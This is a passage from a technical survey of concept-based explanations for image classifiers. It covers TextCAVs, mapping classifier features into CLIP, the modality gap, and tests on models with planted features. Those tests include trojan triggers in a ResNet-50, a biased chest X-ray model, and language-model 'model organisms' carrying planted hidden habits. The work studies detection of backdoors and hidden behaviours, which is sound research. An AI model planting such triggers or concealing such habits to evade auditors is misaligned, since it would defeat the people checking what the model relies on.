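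For TextCAVs, the relevant test maps the class names into the image network's space and picks the name closest to the picture's features. Shipard and colleagues ran it on the same nine datasets, on which CLIP itself averages 65.4%:

| Image network | Pictures mapped into CLIP | Text mapped into the network |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 29.1% | 15.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 32.0% | 29.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 32.9% | 23.6% |
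| DINOv1 | 40.7% | 38.9% |
| DINOv2 | 50.9% | 48.6% |

Mapping text did worse for every network. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 classified 28.1% of images correctly with mapped class names. With its own class weights, it gets 69.8%, according to Huang and colleagues. Class names should be among the easiest texts to map, since the network was trained to separate these classes. Sentences about tubes or broken wires may well be harder to map.

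The choice of training pictures also matters a lot. DINOv2 identified only 5.3% of car models when Shipard and colleagues trained the mapping on ImageNet, but 58.5% when they used unlabelled pictures of cars. The number of pictures mattered surprisingly little. With 1% of ImageNet and proportionally more passes over it, MobileNetV3 averaged 27.8%, nearly as much as with 20% of the dataset. Someone explaining an X-ray classifier should therefore fit the mapping on X-rays, even if only a few thousand are available.

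Moayeri and colleagues also asked people to judge their map. They mapped the class weights $w_k$, which are the gradients in TextCAVs, into CLIP's space as if they were a picture's features. GPT-2, an early language model, then completed the phrase "Image of a" with one word that suited the mapped vector. Paid online workers saw this word next to a collage of pictures from the class and judged whether it was relevant. The workers accepted 95.1% of the words for ResNet-50, and 94.5% and 92.2% for two other networks.

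This suggests that the class weights keep their broad meaning in CLIP's space. But the test is lenient, because "dog" would presumably count as correct for any of ImageNet's many dog breeds. A word for the whole class also doesn't show whether the map preserves the individual concepts.

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* tests individual concepts with pictures from ten classes that people had labelled with attributes. It derives 522 comparisons from the labels, for example that pictures of trucks should score higher for "wheels" than for "wings". For trucks and cars, most comparisons held on most pictures, both in CLIP and after mapping ResNet-18's features to CLIP. The exceptions for trucks involved the concept "text". However, a vector for "wheels" that actually represented "truck" would also pass this test.

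### Comparing text vectors with vectors from labelled pictures

If labelled pictures exist for a few concepts, an analyst can train ordinary concept vectors on them and check whether the text versions agree. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, made such a check. They use CLIP as a surrogate for a vision model, which means that they map the model's features into CLIP's space, remove concepts there with the help of text, and map the result back. To test the maps, they trained concept vectors in the original space on labelled pictures and used them to score pictures at each stage. These are the scores for one set of pictures:

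| Network | Concept | Original features | After the round trip | After removing "horns" in CLIP's space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Horns | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18 | Wings | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| VGG19 | Horns | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| VGG19 | Wings | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The maps worked acceptably for ResNet-18. For VGG19, mapping features to CLIP and back removed most of the difference between horns and wings. Canizales and colleagues suspect this is because the map has to compress 4,096 features into CLIP's 512.

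Removing the text version of "horns" only lowered the ResNet-18 score from 0.65 to 0.42. One would expect a bigger drop if the text vector and the vector from labelled pictures had the same direction. It is hard to say how much bigger, because the procedure sets a concept to its average level, not to zero. Two concepts tested on one set of pictures are also weak evidence.

The same test showed that a map can do well on round trips with ordinary pictures and still fail on edited features. Canizales and colleagues tried two ways of mapping back from CLIP, one trained on pictures and one computed algebraically as the inverse of the first map. Both returned the features of ordinary pictures to roughly their original values. But after they removed "wheels" in CLIP's space, the score for wheels fell from 0.92 to 0.79 with the trained map and rose to 10.6 with the algebraic one. The edited features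 were no longer quite like those of any picture, and the algebraic map greatly amplified the difference. Text embeddings also differ from picture features, so a good round trip for pictures is only weak evidence that a map will work for text.

Even a perfect text vector could disagree with a vector from labelled pictures, because the latter can come from a trained classifier or from the difference between the groups' average features, which is called a pattern. Suppose that a concept raises one feature by 1 and another by 0.5 on average, and that both features also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The pattern-based vector is

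$$\Delta = (1,\ 0.5)$$

and the classifier-based vector is proportional to

$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta \propto (2,\ -1)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the unrelated variation. The cosine between them is only 0.6. For a class whose logit depends on the second feature alone, the two vectors even give scores of opposite sign. Both are correct answers to different questions. The pattern describes how the features change when the concept appears, and the classifier describes how best to detect the concept.

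Schnoor and colleagues show that one can move smoothly between the classifier's vector and the pattern. Ridge regression, a common way to train the classifier, penalizes large weights by an adjustable amount. With a strong penalty, the classifier's vector points in nearly the same direction as the pattern. A newer method, FastCAV, subtracts the average of all pictures from the average of the concept pictures, which gives the pattern multiplied by a constant.

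Vectors from text differ in the same way, depending on the direction of the map. For the best linear map from the classifier to CLIP, the direction in the classifier's space that most increases the similarity with a text $t$ is

$$W^\top t = \Sigma_a^{-1}\,\Sigma_{au}\,t$$

where $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance of the classifier's features and $\Sigma_{au}$ their covariance with CLIP's. The product $\Sigma_{au}t$ contains how strongly each feature varies together with the text's similarity score, so it is a pattern. Multiplying by $\Sigma_a^{-1}$ turns it into a detector. The best map in the other direction gives

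$$h(t) = \Sigma_{au}\,\Sigma_u^{-1}\,t$$

which is the pattern itself if CLIP's features are uncorrelated and vary equally. TextCAVs maps in this direction, so the fairer comparison is with a difference of averages. An analyst should also compute how well two image-based vectors for the same concept agree with each other. If two halves of the labelled pictures give vectors with a cosine of 0.7, nobody should fault a text vector for reaching only 0.65.

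### Fitted on pictures, used on text

The most systematic error comes from the modality gap. CLIP embeds every sentence outside the region of its space that images occupy, but TextCAVs learns its mapping mainly from images.

In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) measured the gap between picture and text embeddings for 23 combinations of a dataset with a version of CLIP or SigLIP, a similar model. A single direction accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the average picture embedding and the average text embedding. An embedding's position along this direction was enough to tell pictures from texts without error, while random directions did no better than guessing.

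This would be harmless for a TextCAVs ranking if all sentences were at the same position along the gap, because a constant offset doesn't change the order. Write $v$ for the gap direction, $\beta_t$ for a text's position along it and $t_\perp$ for the rest of the text embedding. Then the score is

$$w_k\cdot h(t) = w_k\cdot h(t_\perp) + \beta_t\,\big(w_k\cdot h(v)\big)$$

Images vary little along $v$ compared with their distance from the texts, so $h(v)$ may be badly wrong. If $\beta_t$ differs between sentences, this error can change their ranking. For example, if $w_k\cdot h(v)$ should be 0 but is 4, two sentences with $\beta_t$ values of −0.60 and −0.55 differ in score by 0.2 because of the error alone.

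An experiment by Sharma and Saxena shows that $\beta_t$ differs between class names. They subtracted the average picture's position along $v$ from every picture and classified the pictures with CLIP. This changes each class's score in proportion to the $\beta_t$ of its name. As a result, 27% of predictions changed, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. If $\beta_t$ were the same for every name, all the scores for a picture would have changed by the same amount, and no prediction could have changed.

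They compared this with other corrections, which have quite different effects even though people often describe all of them as removing the gap:

| Correction | Change in classification accuracy (points) | Change in recall when matching pictures and captions |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average position along $v$ | −2.1 | −0.07 |
| Remove each embedding's position along $v$ | −2.1 | −0.07 |
| Remove it, then rescale to length 1 | −9.1 | −0.14 |
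| Subtract the average picture or text, then rescale | +2.5 | −0.01 |

Subtracting the full averages worked best, and Canizales and colleagues also use this correction. In TextCAVs, this correction would affect the ranking only through the rescaling. Removing $\beta_t$ from every sentence would delete the unreliable term in the equation above, but the losses in the table suggest that the gap direction also contains some useful information. Nobody seems to have compared these corrections for gradient scores.

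The size of the gap between picture and text embeddings is a poor guide to how well pictures and texts match. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* notes that embeddings can be misaligned even if the gap is zero. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), researchers moved the average picture and text embeddings steadily closer on ten datasets, and accuracy eventually fell. Chowers and colleagues found that narrowing the gap had no consistent effect on performance.

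Researchers also disagree about what causes the gap. According to the survey of earlier work in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), some attribute it to the random starting weights, which place each modality in its own narrow cone, while others find that neither these weights nor the data explain it.

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that a picture's features cannot be rebuilt exactly from text embeddings, because the two occupy differently shaped regions. Their method instead preserves the similarities between pictures, so that two pictures that were close in the original space stay close in the rebuilt one. Rotating all the rebuilt pictures together would not change these similarities, so they add a loss that pulls each rebuilt picture towards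 its original and away from the others. A similar loss might suit mappings between models, but their method works within a single vision-language model.

Shipard and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of mapped text in their experiments to the modality gap. That is plausible but not certain, because their reconstruction loss trains only $g$, so $h$ may be the worse map. A difference in the number of features, which Moayeri and colleagues suspected, can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-18 has 512 features, as many as this version of CLIP, and still lost nine points of accuracy.

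### Errors in the vision-language model itself

Even a perfect mapping would carry over CLIP's own mistakes. Testing CLIP before any mapping can separate these mistakes from mapping errors. On a dataset of 683 plant species, CLIP classified 0.04% of pictures correctly, less than the 0.15% expected from guessing. It could not match the species names to the pictures, so no mapping could have helped. On car models, CLIP reached 63.5% but ResNet-18 with mapped features reached only 1.6%, so the problem there was in the mapping or in ResNet-18 itself.

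A general CLIP may have the same trouble with medical terms as with the plant names, which is presumably why Nicolson and colleagues used BiomedCLIP for X-rays. An analyst who doubts a sentence about feeding tubes could first check whether BiomedCLIP can distinguish X-rays with tubes from those without.

CLIP's score for a familiar word can reflect something other than what the word names. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin et al., 2025) examines concepts that are parts of an object, such as a bird's tail. It compares pictures of a class with the part visible, pictures of the same class without it visible, and pictures of another class that lacks the part. For birds, the average CLIP scores were 15.58 with the part visible, 15.61 without it visible, and 12.73 for the other class. The pictures without the part visible scored higher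 in half of the comparisons, as expected by chance. On the two other datasets, they scored higher in 40% of the comparisons.

So CLIP's score for "tail" seems to depend mostly on whether the picture shows the kind of bird that has such a tail. If medical models behave similarly, their score for "nasogastric tube" may depend mostly on whether the image shows the kind of patient who usually has one. The sentence would then rank high for a collapsed lung because these patients often have collapsed lungs, even if the classifier doesn't use the tube.

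Another weakness is that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, as Moayeri and colleagues observed. To search for a cat that is not indoors, they therefore used separate vectors for "cat" and "indoors" and required a low score for the second. Oddly, Huang and colleagues describe some of their concepts as "a photo of class k, not k'", even though CLIP tends to ignore the word "not".

Radiology reports contain many negated findings. If "no fluid around the lungs" and "fluid around the lungs" have nearly the same embedding, they get nearly the same score, so a sentence that rules out a condition can rank high for it. Removing negated sentences from the candidates would be safer.

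CLIP is also sensitive to rewording that preserves meaning. Chowers and colleagues give an example of an image that CLIP classifies differently when only the caption template changes. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) attributes such failures partly to training, which can succeed even if the text encoder ignores word order. Averaging the embeddings of several phrasings, as most of these methods do, makes the vector less dependent on any one phrasing but can't restore a distinction the encoder doesn't make.

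### When a good fit is misleading

Experiments with other pairs of models also show that a good fit can prove little. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) fitted linear maps between vision models trained without text and language models trained without images. The maps predicted features of new examples fairly well. Removing the objects from pictures made the fit worse, but turning the pictures grey didn't, which suggests that the maps depend more on content than on appearance.

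However, when He and colleagues scrambled the words in the captions, the fit got much worse from pictures to text but not from text to pictures. TextCAVs also maps from text to picture features, so a good fit in that direction is weak evidence that the mapping preserves anything that depends on word order, such as which of two findings a "no" refers to.

Model stitching is a stronger test in one respect, because it checks whether one network can use another's features. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another by training a linear layer between them until the combined network classifies well. Good classification does not necessarily mean that the two networks represent the same things.

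A layer that connects two networks can keep classification accurate without matching their concepts. Suppose one network tells foxes from wolves by ear shape and another by fur colour. If the layer between them turns "large ears" into "orange fur", the combined network will classify every picture correctly, but someone who used this layer to translate concepts would wrongly conclude that the first network uses fur colour.

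Moayeri and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect. They trained the map to classify ImageNet pictures with CLIP's embeddings of the class names, rather than to reproduce CLIP's features. Its accuracy was about 5% higher than the ordinary map's on tasks related to ImageNet and about 11% lower on unrelated ones such as textures and colours. The classification loss didn't penalise the map for losing information that didn't help to separate the classes.

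The reconstruction loss is stricter, but correlated concepts can mislead it too. Suppose that the vision-language model represents feeding tubes and not collapsed lungs, and that the classifier represents collapsed lungs and not tubes. If both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, the best linear map sends

$$\text{tube} \mapsto \rho \times \text{collapsed lung}$$

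and has an $R^2$ of $\rho^2$. With a correlation of 0.9 that is 0.81, better than the map from ResNet-18 to CLIP, although the two models have no feature in common. The tube sentence would get 90% of the score of a perfect "collapsed lung" vector from a classifier that can't detect tubes at all.

On a test set in which tubes were equally common with and without collapsed lungs, the same map's $R^2$ would be −0.81, much worse than always predicting the average. A random sample of held-out X-rays would not expose the error, because it has the same correlation as the training data. The problem disappears if the vision-language model represents tubes and collapsed lungs separately, since the map can then use that model's lung feature to predict the classifier's.

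Comparisons of language models can go wrong in the opposite way, by making a shared feature look unique to one model. To find out what fine-tuning changed, researchers can fit one dictionary of features to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. Each feature has a direction in each model, and a penalty on its size keeps the dictionary simple. A feature whose direction has zero length in the original model can look new even if both models have it.

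The penalty can produce such zeros by itself. Suppose that a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and a smaller strength $\beta$ in the original one. The dictionary reproduces it with strengths $C$ and $B$, chosen to minimize

$$(\beta - B)^2 + (1 - C)^2 + \lambda\,(B + C)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is $C = 1 - \lambda/2$ and

$$B = \max(0,\ \beta - \lambda/2)$$

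With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.08$, the dictionary gives the concept a strength of 0.9 in the fine-tuned model and exactly 0 in the original, although the original model already had the concept. To check a supposedly new feature, one can refit its strength in the original model without the penalty, which here gives the correct value of 0.08.

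## Tests on models with planted features

Even with a perfect mapping, an analyst wouldn't know what the classifier relies on. In an ordinary X-ray model, the true sensitivity to feeding tubes, $w\cdot v$, is unknown, so nobody can check whether a high score for the tube sentence is right. Experimenters can get around this by choosing what the model learns. For example, they can build a training set in which tubes are an easy way to predict a collapsed lung. The trained model will then probably rely on tubes, so a good explanation should rank them near the top.

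Experimenters can also add a feature to every picture that is unrelated to the class, confirm that the model's predictions don't depend on this feature, and check that the explanation leaves it out. This test shows how often a method reports false dependences, whereas planting a feature that the model uses shows how often the method misses real ones.

Training doesn't guarantee that a model learns the planted feature. Each experiment therefore needs evidence of whether it did that doesn't come from the explanation, such as the model's accuracy on pictures with and without the feature.

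### An X-ray model trained to rely on devices

Nicolson and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 on a biased version of their chest X-ray collection. They removed every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device. They then ranked sentences from the radiology reports for this model in the same way as for the ordinary one.

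For atelectasis, the number of device sentences in the top 50 rose from 13 to 44. The concept relevance score fell from 0.56 to 0.04, so only two of the 50 sentences were about the condition. The top five were all about devices, starting with "ET and NG tubes positioned appropriately", which refers to a breathing tube and a feeding tube. The researchers labelled the sentences themselves, but device sentences are easy to recognise, and the change is far too large to be explained by subjective labelling.

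To check that the biased model used devices, the researchers measured its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) on the ordinary test set and on a biased one, from which they had removed the same kind of patients as they had from the training set. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random X-ray without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

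| Label | Relevance score, ordinary model | Relevance score, biased model | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, biased model | AUC, biased model on biased test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| No Finding | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

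The biased model detected atelectasis better when every patient with the condition had a device (AUC 0.81) than when some did not (AUC 0.68). This is separate evidence that the model used devices, because calculating an AUC involves no gradients, text or mapping between models.

The size of the gap is less certain. Nicolson and colleagues give no AUC for the ordinary model on the biased test set, so part of the rise could come from that test set being easier. The AUC for "No Finding" also rose, from 0.85 to 0.94, perhaps because the removed patients were sick people without devices, who are harder to tell from healthy people. Removing patients also left the model with fewer examples of atelectasis, which may explain some of the drop from 0.73 to 0.68 on the ordinary test set.

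The other labels serve as controls. Their relevance scores changed by at most 0.10, so the explanations changed mainly for the class with the planted bias. This would be hard to explain if the rankings were mostly noise.

But the experiment doesn't show that the errors in the scores are small. In the three-axis example from earlier, the true sensitivity to devices was 0.1 and errors added 0.7. If biased training raised the true sensitivity to 3 and the errors stayed at 0.7, the tube sentence would score 3.7 and rightly rank first, as it would without the errors.

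The tube sentence that ranked first for the ordinary model ranked third for the biased one. An analyst who looked only at that sentence could not have told the two models apart. The number of device sentences did distinguish them, but the ordinary model's 13 device sentences still need a separate diagnosis.

### Trojans in an ImageNet model

A trojan is a planted dependence that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a picture contains a certain trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed trojans as a test for explanation methods, because a method that works should help people find the trigger.

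They started from a ResNet-50 and trained it for two more passes over ImageNet with a small number of altered examples. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points. They planted 12 trojans of three types:

| Trigger | Altered training pictures | Pictures on which the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted into the picture, such as a smiley | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole picture, such as jaguar fur | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
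| An object that is really in the picture, such as a fork | 1 in 1,500 for each trigger | 31–43% |

For the last type, the researchers changed only the labels. They found photographs that happened to contain a fork and labelled them "cicada". Afterwards the network classified 30.8% of pictures with a fork as "cicada". It also had four secret trojans, all triggered by real objects, with success rates from 17.6% to 40%.

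A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning used the network. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. For the 12 known trojans, entrants had to produce pictures or captions for each target class. 100 people recruited online then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

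Nicolson entered TextCAVs, again using phrases from a language model. He computed each phrase's sensitivity score in the trojaned network and in a clean ResNet-50, then ranked the phrases by how much higher the score was in the trojaned network. Ranking by the trojaned network's scores alone wouldn't have helped much, since most of the top phrases for "cicada" should be about insects. The online workers saw the top five phrases.

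On average, 29% of participants picked the right trigger, ranging from 8% to 74% across the trojans. If 100 people guess, the share of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the results for the four trojans at 8% and the one at 17% are consistent with guessing. The captions clearly helped for the other seven. The best method in the original benchmark had reached 49%, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page ranks TextCAVs third of the four featured entries.

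TextCAVs did better on real objects than on patches and styles, even though real objects were by far the weakest triggers. This is probably because a method based on phrases can only find features that a phrase on its list describes. "Fork" is an ordinary word, but it's hard to name the texture of elephant skin spread over a whole photograph. Half of the patch and style trojans also worked only on images of one class. For example, a strawberry patch made the model classify a red wolf as a goose but was not meant to affect other animals. A low score in this test can therefore come from a poor list of phrases, even if the gradient and the mapping are both fine.

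The competition let entrants use any method to find the four secret trojans. Nicolson looked for words that seemed odd for the class, typed in related ones, and watched how the scores changed. He identified all four triggers: a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag". Of the five entries, only one other found all four.

This is the best evidence so far that the scores can help a person find a dependence they didn't already know about. But the search was easier than a real one, because Nicolson knew which classes had a trojan, that each had exactly one, and that the trigger was a real object. Someone debugging a hospital's model knows none of this and might, after enough attempts, settle on a plausible but wrong phrase, without organisers who could check the answer as they could in the competition. Nicolson thinks he would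 probably have failed if the secret triggers had been styles.

### Does subtracting a clean model remove the errors?

Ranking phrases by the rise in their score should remove whatever the two models have in common. It isn't obvious that this includes mapping error, because each model has its own feature space and needs its own mapping. For a text embedding $t$, with $G$ for the computed gradient, $h$ for the mapping, $T$ for the trojaned model and $C$ for the clean one, the difference is

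$$S_T - S_C = G_T\cdot h_T(t) - G_C\cdot h_C(t)$$

The best case is a trojaned model that still has nearly the same feature space as the clean one. This is plausible if the clean model is the network from which the trojaned one was made, since two more passes over the training data may not change the features much. Both models can then share one mapping, $h(t) = v + e$, and the difference becomes

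$$(G_T - G_C)\cdot(v + e)$$

Mapping errors now matter only along directions in which the gradient has changed. In the three-axis example, the gradient was (1, 0.1, 0.8) and the mapped vector of the tube sentence was (0.3, 1, 0.5). If planting raises the weight on devices from 0.1 to 0.9, the score of the tube sentence rises from 0.8 to 1.6. This rise comes entirely from the planted change, because the errors on the other two axes cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The leftover weight of 0.8 on the unused axis also cancels, since additional training hardly changes it.

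An error along the planted direction does not cancel. If the mapping wrongly sent a sentence about the lung to (0.7, 0.3, 0), the sentence would rise by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, as if it were partly about devices.

The subtraction works less well if someone trained the clean model separately. The feature spaces are then unrelated, and the two mappings make different errors. If the errors in the two scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $r$, the variance of the error in the difference is

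$$2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

This is smaller than the original $\sigma^2$ only if $r$ is above one half. With unrelated errors, subtracting doubles the variance.

Errors in the text embedding are an exception because they can cancel even between unrelated feature spaces. If CLIP places "fork" too close to "food", both mappings reproduce this error, and each model's score for "fork" includes some of its sensitivity to food. Subtracting the scores removes this added sensitivity if both models respond to food in the same way.

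A difference in scale can also distort the ranking. If all scores are 10% higher in the trojaned model, a phrase that scored 5 in the clean model rises by 0.5 and ranks above a planted phrase that rises from 0 to 0.4. Standardising each model's scores before subtracting would prevent this.

Comparisons with a reference model help in other settings too. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), auditors compared image networks to detect planted undesired behaviour. Methods based on adversarial attacks, helped by hints, gave the right answer every time, while other methods had mixed results. But a hospital rarely has a matching model without the undesired behaviour. If it used another X-ray model as the reference, and that model had also learned to rely on tubes, the subtraction would hide the dependence that the hospital wants to find.

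### Gradients on parts of a picture that the model ignores

Researchers have also used trojans to test pixel-level explanations. Casper and colleagues gave 16 methods pictures that contained the trigger patch and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's position. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model. An imperfect match is hard to interpret, though, because the network may also have responded to other parts of the picture.

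*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) removed this ambiguity with a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each picture consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same pattern of lines. The order of the blocks is random.

Networks trained on these pictures reached 99.99% accuracy, and when the researchers blacked out the null block, almost no prediction changed. The networks didn't need the null block, so a faithful map should highlight only the digit. But the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted the null block, both for a ResNet-18 and for a simple fully connected network. The gradients of networks with adversarial training highlighted only the digit.

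Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient highlights every place where a digit could appear, even when the digit is somewhere else in the picture. They call this feature leakage. To test it, they trained new networks on pictures in which the digit was always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks now highlighted only the top block. The null block was as uninformative as before, so its lack of information can't explain why the gradients highlighted it in the first experiment.

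They also proved the effect for a simplified dataset. Each input has $d$ blocks,

$$x = (\eta g_1,\ \dots,\ y\,u + \eta g_j,\ \dots,\ \eta g_d)$$

where $y$ is the label, 1 or −1, $u$ is a fixed pattern and the terms $\eta g_i$ are weak noise. The block $j$ that contains the pattern is chosen at random from the first half of the blocks. The second half never contains it. The theorem concerns an extremely wide network with one hidden layer that separates the classes by the largest possible margin. It shows that there is such a network whose gradient has the same size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. The gradient therefore identifies the blocks that matter for some inputs, but not the one that matters for this input.

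Shah and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the pixel gradients were left over from the random starting weights. After training, the gradients were at least ten times as large as before and had no correlation with their earlier values. This doesn't rule out leftovers in the last feature layer, where weights in unused directions can still keep their starting values. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and occlusion all leaked too. Occlusion covers part of the picture and records how the output changes, so leakage is not specific to gradients.

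A network that has to recognise digits in either position should respond to pixels in both, and a small change to the null block may well move the logit slightly, so it seems too harsh to call the leaked gradient an error. The mistake is to read the map as a list of what decided this one prediction. TextCAVs does not make that claim, because its list describes a class rather than a single X-ray.

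In real photographs nobody knows in advance which pixels matter, so Shah and colleagues developed a second test, DiffROAR. It keeps the fraction $k$ of pixels with the largest gradients in every picture, sets the rest to zero, and trains a new network on the result. It then does the same with the pixels that have the smallest gradients, and subtracts:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with top } k - \text{accuracy with bottom } k$$

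A random ranking of pixels gives zero on average. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. For ordinary fully connected networks, the gradient ranking did well on photographs of house numbers but no better than chance on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks gave positive results on all four datasets, and these results increased with the strength of the training.

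DiffROAR has the same weakness as the retraining test of RectGrad, because it measures where the information is rather than what the original network relied on. When Shah and colleagues tried it without retraining, the results varied between architectures and datasets. BlockMNIST is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on retraining, but its images are very simple.

### Concepts that occur together

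In his thesis, Nicolson built a similar test for concept vectors. His Elements dataset contains computer-drawn shapes with chosen colours and textures, and the exact rules for each class are known. For example, a picture belongs to "striped triangles" if it contains a striped triangle of any colour. A network can only classify such pictures accurately if it uses the right concepts.

Nicolson trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common. In the second, triangles were the only red shapes. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together. For each network, he trained concept vectors from example pictures in the usual way and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle". The similarity was not positive in the first network and slightly positive in the second. In the third,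 the two vectors were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept. He calls this entanglement.

A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose that each picture contains one shape, that red shifts the features by $\rho$ and triangle by $\tau$, and that the concept vector is the average of the red pictures minus the average of the others. Then

$$v_{\text{red}} = \rho + \big(P(\text{triangle}\mid\text{red}) - P(\text{triangle}\mid\text{not red})\big)\,\tau$$

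In the first version of the data, the bracket is 0. In the third it is 1, so "red" and "triangle" both get the vector $\rho + \tau$, and no method could separate them. In the second version, every red shape is a triangle. If one third of the non-red shapes are also triangles, the bracket is 2/3, and a model that responds only to triangles appears to respond to red. A trained linear classifier partly corrects for this, which may be why Nicolson found only a slight similarity in the second network.

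Even a slight similarity was enough to produce a wrong TCAV score. For "striped triangles", the first network had high TCAV scores only for stripes and triangles, as it should. In the second, red also had a high score. Because TCAV counts only signs, a small but consistent error can give a score close to 1. The same error would affect a TextCAVs ranking less.

Nicolson concludes that the second network probably didn't use red, because it recognized all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. This shows that the network didn't require red, but it could still have treated red as extra evidence. Red always indicated a triangle in the training data, so raising the logit a little for red would have caused no mistakes. One could test this by showing the network a red striped square, which never appeared in its training data.

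On the same dataset, some scores also had the wrong sign. A cross should count against the class "solid red squares", or at least not for it, but the TCAV score for "cross" was high at one layer of the network and low at the next. The concept vectors at every layer identified shapes in new pictures with at least 93% accuracy, so a vector that detects its concept well can still give a misleading score.

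The biased X-ray model very likely did rely on devices, given its AUCs and the disappearance of nearly all sentences about the lung from the top 50. Entanglement could also make device sentences score high, even in a model that ignores devices. If the mapping had learned from data in which collapsed lungs always came with devices, the vectors for device sentences might contain some of the lung direction. But in such a model, sentences about the lung should score at least as high, so they would have stayed in the top 50.

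### What a planted feature cannot show

In every successful detection so far, researchers had deliberately made the dependence strong or provided a clean reference. These results show that the method can find such a dependence, but not that an ordinary model depends on an odd concept in its list. Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so finding one may be much easier than real debugging. In their competition report, they call trojans a "basic sanity check".

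Judging an odd concept also requires knowing how often the method gives a high rank to concepts the model doesn't use. Even a low rate can fill much of the list. If 0.5% of the 5,000 X-ray sentences reach the top 50 through errors alone, they take up 25 of the 50 places. The biased X-ray experiment cannot measure this rate, because sentences about the planted feature filled almost the entire atelectasis list. BlockMNIST and Elements contain features the model doesn't need, but the experiments on them tested pixel gradients and concept vectors made from pictures. A comparable test for TextCAVs would add a device unrelated to any label to the X-rays, confirm that adding or removing it doesn't affect the logits, and count how often sentences about it reach the top 50.

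Results can also depend on how researchers planted the feature. The clearest evidence comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of model organisms, which are models trained to show a particular behaviour so that researchers can test detection methods on them. The researchers planted three harmless habits in small language models: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any military context. They planted each habit in seven ways and tuned the training so that the habit appeared about equally often in each version.

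Some versions were easier to detect than others, which the strength of the habit alone does not explain. One detection method, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's features. It led to the right habit in 41.1% of attempts on average, but in only 10.8% when the researchers had worked the habit into the model's normal training data instead of adding it in a separate step afterwards.

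The researchers also passed the habit on indirectly, by training fresh models on the outputs of the planted ones. The rate for these models was 16.3%. The researchers suggest that a separate training step with artificial texts leaves traces that make the habit easy to find, and that the fresh models don't inherit these traces. Reordering the training data made little difference, so the gaps between training methods are unlikely to be due to chance. But no training method consistently made the habit easiest or hardest to find, and the order changed with the habit, the detection method and the underlying model.

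The same concern applies to image models, although none of these detection methods was a gradient score and a habit of mentioning submarines is not much like a bias in an X-ray classifier. The competition's trojans came from a short extra round of training on altered examples, and planting features this way may make them too easy to detect. The X-ray bias is probably more realistic, because the model learned it together with everything else and hospitals do use more devices on some groups of patients than on others. However, a perfect association between a condition and a device would be unlikely in real records.

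A graded version of the X-ray experiment would address several of these problems. Researchers could remove none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the patients with atelectasis and no device, while keeping the total number of patients with atelectasis the same. For each model, they could compare the number of device sentences in the top 50 with how much higher the atelectasis logit is for X-rays with devices than for similar X-rays without them. If the number of device sentences only starts to rise once the difference in logits is large, researchers can learn little about weak dependences from a low count. If the count is already around 13 in a model whose logits don't respond to devices, then 13 is the method's background level.

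## Changing the model's features to check an explanation

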